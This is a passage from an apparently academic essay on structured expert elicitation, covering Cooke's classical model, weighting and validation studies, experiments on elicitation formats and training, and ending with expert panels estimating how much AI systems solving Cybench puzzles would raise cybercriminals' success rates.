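where Cᵢ is the calibration score and Iᵢ the average information score. Experts whose calibration score is below the cut-off get a weight of zero. Calibration matters far more than information here, because calibration scores on one panel often differ by factors of thousands, and information scores by a factor of about three. If the colleague's information score were 2 and the forester's were 1, he would still get only about 0.02% of the weight even without a cut-off.

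To choose the cut-off, the analyst tries each expert's calibration score in turn, forms the resulting group distribution, and scores it on the seed questions as if it were another expert. The analyst then keeps the cut-off whose distribution scores best. In *Response to discussants* (2008), Cooke credits this idea to Simon French. Analysts can also use each expert's information score on the target question itself, instead of the average over the seed questions, so that an expert counts for less on a target she is unsure about.

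### A distribution nobody gave

None of this changes the experts' answers. The colleague's quantiles stay on record as he gave them, even if he gets no weight. Cooke and his co-authors now prefer the term "statistical accuracy" to "calibration" because engineers took "calibration" to mean that analysts adjust the judgements, as they would an instrument.

The group distribution is the weighted average of the experts' distributions. If Fᵢ(x) is the probability that expert i gives to values up to x, the group's probability is

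F(x) = w₁F₁(x) + w₂F₂(x) + … + wₙFₙ(x)

Each Fᵢ spreads the expert's probability evenly within each bin, which already adds detail that the expert didn't state.

Hanea and Nane illustrate the averaging with three experts who judge a percentage. The 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles are 5, 15 and 25 for the first expert, 40, 50 and 60 for the second, and 70, 85 and 90 for the third. Their weights are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The same quantiles of the averaged distribution are about 5, 18 and 79. Each expert gave a 90% interval 20 points wide. The averaged distribution, which doesn't resemble what any of the three believes, has a 90% interval more than 70 points wide and a separate hump around each expert's answer.

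Even experts with no weight can affect the result, because their answers help set the range. In a study of ice sheets and sea level, only two experts had weight in the best combination. Removing a third expert, who had no weight, lowered the combination's calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3.

The group distribution is sometimes one expert's. In 12 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke (2017) examine in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, the combination had exactly the same scores as the best single expert, as happens when the cut-off removes everyone else. The client then receives one person's stated judgement, but it is still unknown whether that person held it before the elicitation.

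Combined distributions tend to be much better calibrated than individual ones. Hanea and Nane found that 73% of 322 experts in studies before 2006 had calibration scores below 0.05. Only 6.7% of 222 combinations, three from each of 74 studies, scored that low, although many had weights chosen to fit the same seed questions. So the best-calibrated distribution from a study is often one that no expert gave.

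### Do the weights work on new questions?

Colson and Cooke's 33 professional studies date from between 2006 and March 2015 and cover subjects as different as volcanoes, air traffic control and carp in Lake Erie. Panels of 4 to 21 experts answered 7 to 17 seed questions. On those questions, performance weights gave a better combined score (calibration times information) than equal weights in all but one study, and the typical ratio of the two scores was about 3.4. But this comparison favours performance weights, because the analysts had set those weights using the same answers.

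In *Comments*, Clemen (2008) tested the method on questions that were not used to set the weights. For each of 14 studies, he removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others, and used the new weights to predict the removed answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in nine studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favourable to performance weights would happen about 21% of the time.

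Cooke replied that removing questions one at a time is unfair to performance weights. When the analyst removes a question that an expert answered badly, the expert's score on the remaining questions rises, so the expert gets more weight in predicting the question they got wrong. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin. One expert gives heads a probability of 0.8, the other gives it 0.2, and their weights depend on how well they predict the tosses. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they have equal weights, and their combined probability of heads is 0.5. If we remove one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined probability of tails falls to 0.32. If we remove a head instead, the combined probability of heads falls to 0.32. Over ten tosses, the combination looks about 100 times worse than it should, since (0.32 ÷ 0.5)¹⁰ is about 0.01.

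The bias is real, and Cooke suggests that it partly explains Clemen's result. He preferred to set the weights on half of the seed questions, test them on the other half, and then swap the halves. Thirteen studies had enough questions for this, and performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 tests. Cooke puts the probability of this happening by chance at 0.0012, but the binomial formula gives about 0.005. Even that assumes the tests are independent, though each study supplied two tests with the same experts. The evidence is still fairly good, but weaker than it would be if Cooke's figure were right.

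Colson and Cooke later set the weights on 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the other 20%, averaging over every possible split. A study with ten seed questions has 45 such splits, each with two test questions. Performance weights had the better combined score in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. Their typical advantage fell from a factor of 3.4 to about 1.4. This method may still have some of the bias that Cooke described, since the questions an analyst holds out affect the weights in the same direction. If so, the true advantage would be somewhat larger.

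The advantage came entirely from the information score. On the test questions, the average calibration score with performance weights was about 75% of the score with equal weights, while the information score was about twice as high. Colson and Cooke call the loss of calibration an out-of-sample penalty and consider it small, because individual experts' scores can differ by a factor of ten thousand. But a client who mainly wants to avoid surprises could reasonably prefer equal weights, because the combined score assumes a particular trade-off between calibration and information that the client may not want.

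Colson and Cooke also cite a test of how close the median came to the truth, which the model doesn't reward. Eggstaff and co-authors tried every split of the seed questions in 62 studies, and the median under performance weights was closer to the truth than the median under equal weights in 74% of their predictions. The 75 million predictions overlap heavily, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent predictions would. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies and then no significant difference across 40, although Colson and Cooke report that some of Lin and Cheng's scores don't match the published ones.

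In *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) extended the collection to 49 studies. Performance weights beat equal weights on the test questions in 42 of them, though their average calibration score was again lower (0.43 against 0.54). Cooke and his coauthors say such results support the method but don't validate the combination in any particular study. In a San Diego study of surgical procedures, for instance, performance weights had the better combined score on the questions used to set them, but equal weights scored more than twice as high on the test questions. Cooke invented the method and wrote or co-wrote most of this evidence, but he has also made much of the data public so that others can check it.

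### An incentive to be honest

Clemen also asked whether the weights reward experts for reporting their beliefs honestly on each question. The combined score is proper only in the long run, and only for the frequencies an expert expects over a whole set of questions. Suppose the forester honestly reports 90% intervals for two plantations, so she expects 0.2 misses in total. If she instead gives one interval she is 80% sure of and another she is certain of, she still expects 0.2 misses. The calibration score depends only on the totals, so it gives her no reason to prefer the honest pair.

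Cooke replied that rewarding individual answers and finding accurate, informative combinations are different goals. He compares two forecasters who each give probabilities of rain for 1,000 days, using each of ten values from 5% to 95% on 100 days. For the first forecaster, it rains on 5% of the days given 5%, 15% of the days given 15%, and so on. For the second, it never rains on days given less than 50% and always rains on days given more. A quadratic rule that scores each day separately gives the second forecaster the higher score, 0.835 against 0.665, even though the second is wildly miscalibrated. Colson and Cooke add that someone who gives every coin toss a 50% chance of heads gets the same total under such a rule whether the coin lands heads on 50 of 100 tosses or on all 100.

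These examples show that scoring each answer separately can hide poor calibration, but they don't resolve Clemen's worry. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella would do better with the second forecaster, who in effect always knows whether it will rain. An expert who is honest about her probabilities on average can still misreport any one of them. This may be a minor defect for a client who wants a good group distribution, but it matters more to anyone who treats a single answer as a record of what the expert believed.

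Suppose the forester is honest, but practice questions show that her 90% intervals contain the truth only 60% of the time, so she starts giving wider ones. If she now thinks the extremes are more likely, she is reporting a revised credence. If she feels as sure as before but adds a margin because she knows how the analyst will score her, her answers have become more accurate but less faithful to what she believes. The seed questions can't distinguish these cases, because the intervals and the outcomes are the same in both.

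### Weighting an IDEA panel

Hemming and colleagues applied the classical model to the 58 people who had completed the IDEA study of the Great Barrier Reef. Participants had given limits, a best guess and their level of confidence, so the researchers had to convert these answers into quantiles. They rescaled each interval to 90% confidence, then treated its ends as the 5% and 95% quantiles and the best guess as the median. The model doesn't allow equal quantiles, so when a participant had given zero for more than one of these, the researchers replaced the zeros with small, slightly different numbers. The scores therefore measure quantiles that the researchers inferred and that participants may never have had in mind.

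Only 23 of the 58 experts had calibration scores above 0.05. The best score was 0.53, while the highest possible on 13 questions is 0.93. That gap could easily be luck, since one more true value outside the 90% interval is enough to account for it.

The study also compared two ways of weighting experts equally. IDEA usually averages their limits and best guesses separately, and the classical model averages their whole distributions. In an example from Cooke and colleagues, one expert's 90% interval runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 10 to 11. Averaging the limits gives an interval from 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the distributions keeps the probability near the two original intervals. In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, averaging quantiles such as these limits gave a calibration score below 0.05 in 18 studies, while averaging distributions did so in one.

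The reef panels showed a similar pattern. With equal weights, the eight groups' median combined score was 0.14 when the researchers averaged the quantiles and 0.41 when they averaged the distributions. Versions of performance weighting that choose the best cut-off seemed to improve the scores further, but they were tested on the same questions that had set the weights. Hemming and colleagues conclude that performance weights can improve an IDEA panel's judgements, but that nobody can guarantee this in advance.

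### The classical model and the Sheffield method in one elicitation

Williams, Wilson and Wilson ran both methods with the same experts in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*. Three consultants who specialise in the nervous system were helping to plan a trial of a new test for motor neurone disease. They answered ten seed questions on their own, then worked through the same questions as a Sheffield group. To test the classical model, the researchers predicted each seed answer by weighting the experts on their scores for the other nine.

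| | Quadratic score (higher is better) | Logarithmic score (lower is better) | Squared error of the median (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheffield method | 0.64 | 34.9 | 18.8 |
| Classical model | 0.50 | 36.3 | 14.7 |
| Equal weights | 0.51 | 37.3 | 26.6 |
| Expert 1 | 0.18 | 48.5 | 2,939.8 |
| Expert 2 | 0.19 | 45.9 | 26.9 |
| Expert 3 | 0.29 | 40.2 | 24.7 |

The Sheffield group did best on two of the three measures, and the classical model did best on the third. With three experts and ten questions, this is weak evidence for either method. The squared errors also depend on each question's units, so one question with a large answer can dominate the total. Cooke considers removing seed questions one at a time to be biased against his model. But the Sheffield group had an unusual first stage. The experts gave their individual answers through a web application without a facilitator,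 and some turned out to be unclear about what certain quantities in the trial meant.

The classical model weighted the experts by their answers to the seed questions, giving the first expert no weight and the other two weights of 0.52 and 0.48. In the Sheffield meeting, all three could influence one another, and they tended to agree on narrower distributions than either formula produced. They may have learned from the discussion, or they may have become overconfident.

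One target was the probability that the new test would detect the disease in patients whom the standard test would detect only six months later. The equally weighted average made values near 0.8 and near 1 likely, but values near 0.9 unlikely. Williams and co-authors saw no plausible reason why the test should behave like that. The gap comes from averaging experts who disagreed and shouldn't be read as a medical opinion. Experts in a Sheffield group can reject a curve with such a gap, but they have no chance to object when a formula is applied after they have left.

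### What skill shows about belief

If some experts are reliably better than others, they may already have better probabilities in mind before anyone asks. Cooke and colleagues tested whether the differences between experts could be luck. For each of the 49 studies, they made 1,000 scrambled panels by randomly shuffling the answers to each question among the experts. If performance depended only on chance, such as which questions happened to suit which expert, the real panels should look much like the scrambled ones.

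The forester and her colleague show why they might not. Their calibration scores of 0.83 and 0.0001 average about 0.42. If we swap their answers to two suitable questions, their counts become 2, 3, 3, 2 and 3, 3, 2, 2, and their scores become about 0.10 and 0.01, which average less than 0.06. Shuffling spreads the bad answers across the experts. Since the score falls steeply with each extra miss, a panel with one good expert and one bad one averages higher than a panel with two mediocre ones.

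The real panels' average calibration score was above the scrambled panels' median in 42 of the 49 studies, and above their 95th percentile in 20, when chance would produce two or three. This is strong evidence that the differences aren't all luck, although Cooke and colleagues estimate that rejecting luck as the explanation in every study would be a mistake in about 22% of them.

This persistence runs from question to question within one study, so the test doesn't show that an expert who does well this year will do well in five years. It also doesn't show why the good experts do well. An expert who always gives wide intervals will be better calibrated than colleagues who always give narrow ones, even if they all know the same amount about volcanoes. Some of the stable difference between experts may therefore come from caution. An expert could bring both caution and knowledge to the interview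 without having any particular probability in mind, just as a good translator can translate a sentence she has never seen.

Poor scores are just as hard to interpret. Of the 516 experts in the 49 studies, only 133 had calibration scores above 0.05. The others may have held overconfident beliefs and reported them accurately, or they may have had no definite 5% and 95% quantiles and picked numbers that felt extreme enough. O'Hagan's taxi exercise, in which people treated "95% confident" and "almost sure" alike, makes the second explanation plausible for at least some of them.

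The choice of seed questions also affects what a good score can show. Hanea and Nane say that seed questions should make experts combine several uncertainties, as the target questions will, rather than only test memory. An expert who does well on such questions has shown that she can work out good probabilities for quantities she may never have considered. This is a reason to trust her answer about the company's site, and it is equally good whether she already had that answer in mind or worked it out when asked.

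## Experiments on question format, training and repeated asking

An expert who scores badly on seed questions may have mistaken beliefs, or may have good beliefs and express them badly. In *Developing a reference protocol for structured expert elicitation in health-care decision-making*, Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021) tried to separate these explanations by giving everybody the same kind of evidence and asking about it in different ways. If people who have seen equally good evidence give systematically different probabilities when the format changes, the difference must come from the format rather than their knowledge.

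### Seventy-two students and two pills

The participants were 72 students at the University of York, mostly undergraduates, with a health background or in clinical training. Each played a game with two new pills to try. On each simulated clinic day, the student chose a pill, treated between 6 and 13 patients and saw how many became symptom-free. Afterwards, the student judged what proportion of all patients would become symptom-free on the better pill. The researchers paid more for accurate answers.

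The researchers knew exactly what evidence each student had seen, so they could use Bayes' theorem to calculate the distribution it supported and compare that with the student's. A single answer to an ordinary seed question doesn't allow this comparison, because the true value doesn't show how uncertain the expert should have been.

In the first experiment, each student played four games. They gave quartiles in two and placed chips in bins, the roulette method from the Sheffield workshops, in the other two. With each method, they saw 25 days of steady results in one game and 10 days of much more variable results in the other. The experiment produced 288 distributions.

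With both formats, students on average centred their distributions very close to the right value, but they did much worse on the width. The typical distribution's standard deviation was nearly four times the correct value after 25 steady days and about half the correct value after 10 variable days. Students did not adjust enough for the quality of the evidence. Quartile questions tended to produce wider distributions than chips when the evidence was good, but similar widths when it was poor.

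Suppose a student has seen about 240 patients, 40% of whom recovered. She should be about 95% sure that the true proportion lies between 34% and 46%. If her distribution is four times too wide, her range runs from about 16% to 64%. She may be underconfident, or she may be describing how much the days varied instead of how unsure she is about the overall proportion. On a day with nine or ten patients, the share who recover will typically differ from 40% by about 16 percentage points. Bojke and colleagues worry that clinicians also confuse variation with uncertainty when they draw on their own experience. Some of the width may also come from the analysts, who had to assume that each student's lower and upper limits marked a 98% interval before they could fit a curve.

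The centre of the distribution therefore passes the equivalence test, and the width partly fails it. The students seem to have had a fairly definite idea of how well the pill worked and a much vaguer idea of how uncertain they should be about it. The wider distributions were further from what the evidence supported, which counts against one reason for preferring quartile questions, namely the view of many health analysts that wider distributions better represent an expert's uncertainty.

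The experiment compares each answer with what an ideal reasoner would have believed, so it does not measure fidelity. A student who miscounted the recoveries could have reported a mistaken belief perfectly. Bojke and colleagues call the skill they measured "probabilistic accuracy". It covers both drawing a conclusion from the observations and putting that conclusion into numbers, two steps that a theory of discovery needs to distinguish.

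### A population nobody had seen

The second experiment comes closer to testing whether people can construct a good answer on the spot. The patients now belonged to two groups, and 35% of the larger group and 65% of the smaller one recovered. After 15 days, students judged the recovery rate first for a population with the same mix of patients they had observed, then for one split equally between the groups.

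If 80% of the patients came from the larger group, the first answer should be about 41% and the second 50%. The students had never seen an equally split population and had no reason to think about one until they were asked, yet they answered the second question about as accurately as the first. Anyone who repeated the first answer would have been about nine points too low, and if many students had done so, it would probably have shown in the averages. Bojke and colleagues caution that the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest loss of accuracy, and that real extrapolations are often harder than reweighting two groups. Still, this is a fairly clear case of people accurately building a number they did not already have.

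Students who were too sure or too unsure on one question tended to err the same way on the other. This supports the suspicion, raised by the scores in Cooke's classical model, that part of what looks like an expert's skill is a habit of giving wide or narrow ranges regardless of the question.

### Format and willingness to revise

In the last two experiments, students saw answers attributed to other people and could then revise their own distributions. The researchers had invented these answers and placed them on the side of the truth. Students were more likely to revise when the answers disagreed with their own, and those who had placed chips revised more often than those who had given quartiles.

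| | Revised after placing chips | Revised after giving quartiles |
|---|---|---|
| Saw one summary of a group | 20 of 35 (57%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Saw three individuals' answers | 19 of 34 (56%) | 8 of 38 (21%) |

The randomisation that Bojke and colleagues describe determined which answers a student saw but not which format the student used, so students using the two formats may have differed in other ways. But the format could also be responsible for the difference. Moving a few chips may be less work than rethinking three quartiles. Students found chips easier to use, and 47 of the 72 said they would choose them next time. Or a row of chips may feel more provisional than a typed number. If the format did make the difference, the share of people who stick to their first answer is a poor measure of how firmly they believe it. The small number of revisions in an IDEA panel would then be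 weak evidence of settled opinions, because another answer format might have produced twice as many.

### Drawing a distribution

Other researchers have reported larger advantages for graphical formats. *Application and Evaluation of an Expert Judgment Elicitation Procedure for Correlations* cites several studies to support the view that roulette improves accuracy and counters overconfidence. In one of them, 619 adults recruited online saw 100 numbers between 1 and 10, drawn from a large bag of numbered balls, for 0.6 seconds each. They then had to imagine another 100 draws from the same bag. Some showed the new sample by placing 100 virtual balls in ten columns. Others answered questions in words, for example by giving the value of the 11th, 50th or 90th ball if the new sample were lined up from smallest to largest.

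Those who drew the sample were substantially more accurate across ten measures, and the order in which the numbers had appeared seemed to affect them less. The researchers reasoned that if people's mental picture of the numbers were distorted, both formats should produce similar errors. If one format removes most of the error, people probably had an accurate picture and the other format kept them from expressing it.

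This is one of the better experimental arguments for discovery, and it is persuasive for this task. But the drawing mostly recovered a memory of how often each number had appeared. The forester's uncertainty about the yield of a single site is different, because she has no set of past draws to reproduce. The students judging the pills also had to get from remembered results to uncertainty about one unknown proportion, and they made large errors in width even with chips. The two experiments are compatible if people store frequencies quite well and work out their uncertainty only when asked.

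An interface can also introduce error when people don't have to work out the probabilities themselves. *Comparing input interfaces to elicit belief distributions* (2023) reports a preregistered online experiment on how closely people could match a fixed target distribution. They came closer to the target, and with less bias, when they clicked and dragged the shape of a curve than when they typed numbers, moved several sliders or used controls like those on a popular forecasting website. Hu (2020), in a conference poster on four studies, also found smaller errors when people built a distribution from markers than when they used sliders.

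Some people report even a fixed target badly, so a difference between formats doesn't prove that there was nothing to measure. The same project collected people's own predictions of the temperature in New York City in 2022 and 2042. The click-and-drag curves were smoother, with fewer odd spikes. That may mean they were closer to what people believed, but the tool might just as well encourage smoothness, and without a target nobody can tell which.

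### Two answers from the same clinicians

Experiments with students and online workers can show how question formats affect answers, but the participants formed their credences about pills and numbered balls only minutes before reporting them. Grigore, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments*, asked specialists in prostate cancer the same questions twice. One hormone treatment can cause a brief surge in testosterone, which in some patients leads to pressure on the spinal cord. The specialists judged what proportion of those patients would become paraplegic. No published data could settle this, and an economic model comparing the treatment with another drug, degarelix, depended on the answer.

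Each expert answered once by roulette, placing 20 crosses on a chart, and once by a "hybrid" method. In the hybrid method, the expert gave the lowest, highest and most likely values. A formula then divided that range into four intervals, and the expert gave a probability for each. The researchers randomised the order of the methods and held a short unrelated conversation between the two, to make it harder to carry over the first answer.

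Of 27 specialists invited, seven took part and six finished. When the researchers averaged the six experts' distributions with equal weights, roulette gave a mean of 0.10, while the hybrid method gave a mean of 0.14 and a slightly wider distribution. Yet when the researchers showed the experts smooth curves fitted to their answers, every expert accepted every curve as an accurate picture of their beliefs, without changes.

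For the elicited distributions, this is close to the test that a Sheffield facilitator could run by showing the forester a second curve. At least some of these experts endorsed two different distributions for the same quantity in a single session, which lasted about half an hour on average. Any carry-over from the first answer would have made the two more alike, so the real effect of the format could be larger. But an expert can have a fairly definite opinion and still think two similar curves represent it equally well. The result is therefore better evidence that expert beliefs are imprecise than that the experts had no beliefs to elicit. The sample was also very small, with only six people.

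The experts' remarks are at least as informative as the averages. One said of the hybrid method that "it's making me think more, might be more accurate". This expert evidently saw the method as an aid to thinking and not only as a way to record conclusions already reached. The seventh specialist gave up on roulette, complaining that 20 crosses were too few and that combining several kinds of patient into one distribution made the question too broad. Someone who already had a distribution for the whole population would not have needed to combine them.

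Grigore and colleagues also weighted the experts by their answers to one seed question. Under roulette, two experts who had given opposite answers to the main question received more than 90% of the weight. Under the hybrid method, the weight was spread much more evenly. The weighted means were 0.09 and 0.19, further apart than the unweighted ones. Weights based on a single seed question are bound to be unstable, but the example shows that the format can change which experts are rated best as well as what they say.

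None of this affected the decision. Depending on the method, choosing degarelix over the treatment that causes the surge cost between about £162,600 and £175,500 for each extra year of life in full health, far more than the £20,000 to £30,000 the UK's health service was likely to pay. All four distributions were good enough in Winkler's sense, although the choice of method could have changed a closer decision.

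### Repeating an answer

Johnson and co-authors (2010) instead kept the format the same and asked again later. Twelve academic specialists who treat pulmonary hypertension (high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs) judged the chance that a patient would survive three years with and without the drug warfarin, by sticking dots worth 5% each into bins on a line. *Application and Evaluation of an Expert Judgment Elicitation Procedure for Correlations* cites the study as evidence that this technique, called the roulette method, is reliable.

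The specialists' repeated answers had an intraclass correlation of 0.93, meaning that 93% of the variation in answers came from differences between people and the rest from individuals answering differently on different occasions. This is a high correlation, but the size of each person's shifts depends on how much the group disagrees. If the specialists' estimates had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between people, each person's answers would still vary by about 4 points between occasions. In a group that mostly agreed, the same correlation would mean much smaller shifts.

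High reliability means the specialists were not placing their dots more or less at random. But they may have held no credence before the first session and, like the forester who says 30% on Monday and again on Friday, either remembered their first answers or worked them out again from the same knowledge.

A longer gap between sessions would weaken memory of the dots, but it would also give people time to learn something new. Asking dozens of questions in the first session would make individual answers harder to remember. Changing the format for the second session, or asking about deaths instead of survival, would be more revealing because remembering the picture of dots would help less. An answer that stayed consistent across these changes would be more than a remembered response, though an expert who worked it out afresh by the same reasoning each time would also be consistent.

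Researchers have seldom run even the simple version. Bojke and colleagues draw on a systematic review of 33 studies that elicited beliefs for Bayesian analyses. Only two tested reliability, and none tested responsiveness, which is whether the answers change when they should. Reliability alone isn't worth much, since a specialist who gave the same answer regardless of the evidence would be perfectly reliable.

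### Two readings of better calibration

Training can make people better calibrated. In *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors* (1982), Alpert and Raiffa asked students for ranges that should have missed the true value only 2% of the time. The ranges missed far more often than that, and feedback reduced the misses but still left far too many. In *Training for Calibration* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff put people through eleven sessions of 200 judgements, with detailed feedback after each. Nearly all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. It carried over modestly to some related tasks and not at all to others.

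How an elicitation team should train its experts is less certain. Bojke and colleagues conclude from their review that just warning people about bias doesn't work reliably, and that training has to explain what a bias is and teach ways to avoid it. They also suggest using seed questions as practice, provided everyone on the panel knows the subject.

Suppose the forester's 90% intervals contain the truth 60% of the time before training and 85% of the time afterwards. Her beliefs may not have changed. She may have used "90%" as loosely as O'Hagan's taxi trainees seem to have used "95%", then learned from feedback what the number means. In that case, her reports now match her beliefs more closely. Alternatively, she may really have been 90% sure, then learned from feedback that she knows less about trees than she thought. In that case, she has formed a new credence, and her old intervals are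 the more faithful record of what she used to believe.

Participants in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiment improved quickly, which fits either reading, since one round of feedback is enough to learn what a scale means or to learn that one is overconfident. The poor transfer to other tasks is slight evidence against the idea that they learned the scale, because someone who has learned what "90%" means should be able to use it on any question, unless the new task makes the scale hard to recognize.

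*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers et al., 2014) describes training given to forecasters in the same IARPA competition in which the IDEA protocol did well. The training taught them to look for a reference class (how often similar events have happened before) and to average several estimates. Both are ways of working out a probability, so a forecaster who follows the advice does more than express an existing belief in better numbers.

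The training also improved resolution, which is how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. Relabelling the scale can't improve resolution. If a forecaster learns to say 70% wherever she used to say 90%, and changes her other numbers in the same consistent way, her calibration may improve, but she still groups the events in the same way. To improve her resolution, she has to judge some events differently or report her judgements less erratically. I think the trained forecasters probably formed better credences, though less erratic reporting could explain part of the gain.

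A direct test would need a measure of belief that doesn't use the scale being trained. Before training, the forester could choose between two bets with the same prize, one that the yield will fall inside her "90%" interval and one on drawing a red ball from a bag in which 70 of 100 balls are red. If she prefers the bag, she was not 90% sure of her interval, and any later widening is at least partly better reporting. If she prefers her interval even when 85 of the balls are red, she meant roughly what she said. If she then switches to the bag after training, without having learned anything about the site, her confidence has changed. The bets are also a form of elicitation and could make her reconsider, so some trainees should face them only at the end.

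A second design, based on the experiments on format, avoids bets. Researchers could randomly assign people to training or to an unrelated task of the same length, then test everyone in two ways. In the first test, people would reproduce a distribution shown to them, as in the click-and-drag experiment. In the second, they would watch simulated patients and give their own distribution, as the York students did. If training improved only the first result, it would have taught people to report distributions more accurately. If it improved only the second, they would have learned to draw better conclusions from evidence. The experiment wouldn't show what any individual believed beforehand.

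### What asking does to the next answer

All of these designs assume that answering a question does not much change the expert's judgment, which may be wrong. Psychologists have known for some time that choosing one option over another can create a preference for it. In *Sometimes it does hurt to ask*, White, Pothos and Busemeyer (2014) tested whether stating an impression, without choosing anything, can also affect later judgments. In their experiments, saying how they felt about one picture changed how people judged the next, compared with seeing the first picture and saying nothing.

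These were feelings about images, which have no correct answer, and an expert on blight has much more to base her judgement on. But elicitation research lacks this kind of design. In a two-round protocol such as IDEA, everyone gives a first estimate, so we can't tell what the second would have been without it. The first answer might commit an expert to a position, or it might prompt her to think of something she would otherwise have missed. To test whether it affects the second answer, researchers could give every forester the same new report on needle blight, ask a random half for a probability before they read it, and ask everyone afterwards. If the two halves differed at the end, the early question would have changed the later belief, or at least the later answer.

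The same thing could happen between questions in one sitting. Bojke and colleagues suggest asking for the limits before the median, as the Sheffield and IDEA protocols do. This is sensible advice, but the first answer can affect the second in any order, so it replaces one influence with another that seems less harmful.

### Coherent answers from an arbitrary start

Feedback makes an expert's answers fit together, but a coherent set of answers may not have a real belief behind it. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked students whether they would buy various products at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with higher digits offered more, even though the digits are unrelated to what a product is worth. Their prices were still orderly, in that students would pay more for a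 better wine than for an ordinary one, whatever their digits.

The experiment concerns prices, which can't turn out to be false the way forecasts can. But orderly forecasts, like orderly prices, need not come from a stable starting value. Suppose two foresters have the same evidence about blight, and a stray figure leads one to put the chance of an outbreak within ten years at 0.20 and the other at 0.40. The facilitator asks each to divide this chance between outbreaks starting in the first five years and those starting in the second five. The first forester says 0.10 and 0.10, and the other says 0.20 and 0.20. Both foresters' answers add up correctly, and both foresters consider the two periods equally risky. They would both pass a check for coherence, even though one thinks an outbreak is twice as likely as the other does.

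The foresters may well have known before the interview that the two periods were equally risky. If so, elicitation discovered that the two probabilities were equal but built their numerical value. This may be common, since people often find it easier to say which of two things is more likely than to say how likely either is.

To test whether feedback does more than remove contradictions, a facilitator should therefore vary the starting point. She could first ask some experts whether the chance is above 0.10 and others whether it is above 0.60, then give everyone the same evidence and checks. If the two groups end up close together, their knowledge is strong enough to overcome the effect of the first question. If both groups become coherent but stay apart, the checks have removed the contradictions but not the arbitrary influence of that question.

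## Structured elicitations of AI misuse risk

An arbitrary starting point should bias experts' estimates most when they know little that would pull them away from it. Researchers who study the misuse of AI have used the IDEA protocol, in which experts give private estimates before and after a discussion, on questions that most of their experts had probably never considered. A typical question is how much more often a crime would succeed if the criminals had an AI system of a given ability.

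### Five puzzles and a hypothetical model

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour online workshop with specialists in computer security and AI. The researchers wanted to turn scores on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for measuring an AI system's abilities, into estimates of risk. They used Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, each listed with the time the fastest human team took to solve it.

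For each of five of these puzzles, the experts assumed that it was the hardest one a language model could solve and judged the probability that a criminal group using the model would succeed in creating malicious software, one step in an attack on a large company. The organisers told them that the probability without AI was 25%, a figure from professional forecasters in another study.

Nine of the 20 people invited took part. Two left after an hour, and the researchers excluded two others who had misunderstood the question, so five complete sets of answers remained. The experts worked in two groups, with people from the same organisation split between them. For each puzzle, they had seven and a half minutes to read the material and give a first estimate, five minutes for discussion and two and a half minutes to revise. The table shows the range of estimates in each group, including those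 from the two people who left early.

| Fastest human time | Group A before discussion | Group A after | Group B before discussion | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 27–35% | 28–29% | 25–75% | 25.5–30% |
| 42 minutes | 35–55% | 35–45% | 25.1–30% | 27–28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 30–50% | 32–45% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 40–60% | 55–60% | 32–35% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 65–75% | 70–75% | 37–38% | 38% |

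On the hardest puzzle, the five final answers averaged 58%, but none was within 11 points of that. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited skills, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that competition puzzles are isolated problems while real operations are messy, and that few people know how to use such a model well.

Most second estimates were close to the first. Of 29 pairs, ten were identical and another 12 differed by three points or less. The largest change, from 75% to 30%, came on the first puzzle. The expert recorded no reason for it but began the next puzzle at 25.1%, so the 75% was probably a misreading. The next largest, from 40% to 55%, brought an expert's estimate close to those of the other two members of Group A. The expert could have heard a good argument or been reluctant to disagree with the others.

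Discussion never widened the range within a group, and usually narrowed it. But on the two hardest puzzles it increased the gap between the groups' averages, from 18 to 25 points and from 32 to 34. People moved towards whoever happened to be in their group. The two remaining members of Group B gave identical final answers on four of the five puzzles, including 25.5% and 33%, and they probably didn't both have those numbers in mind before the discussion.

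The groups were tiny and the researchers didn't assign people to them at random, so the members may have disagreed from the start. On the first puzzle, however, six of the seven initial answers lay between 25% and 35%. By the second puzzle, the groups' initial answers no longer overlapped. A harder puzzle may have exposed an existing disagreement, or the first discussion may have already influenced the members. One comment suggests that earlier discussion did affect the estimates made "before discussion", at least for later puzzles. When giving a first estimate for the last puzzle, a member of Group B wrote that the discussion had shifted their focus from how hard the puzzle was to whether it resembled a real network.

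The 25% baseline also affected the answers. An expert who says 25.1% means that the model would hardly help. Another expert gave a first estimate of 65% for the last puzzle, explaining that the plan was to "grade it a bit higher than the previous one". The puzzles always came in order of difficulty, and some participants said afterwards that this had inclined them to raise their estimates each time. The result somewhat resembles the orderly prices that students based on their social security digits. Unlike those digits, the baseline was a serious estimate, but nobody knows what the experts would have said if it had been 40%.

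### Fifty answers and one product

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach from one step to a whole attack. It presents nine risk models of different cybercrimes, but a human panel estimated the effect of AI in only one, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company, in which criminals lock or steal the company's data and demand payment. Nine of the 43 specialists approached agreed to take part.

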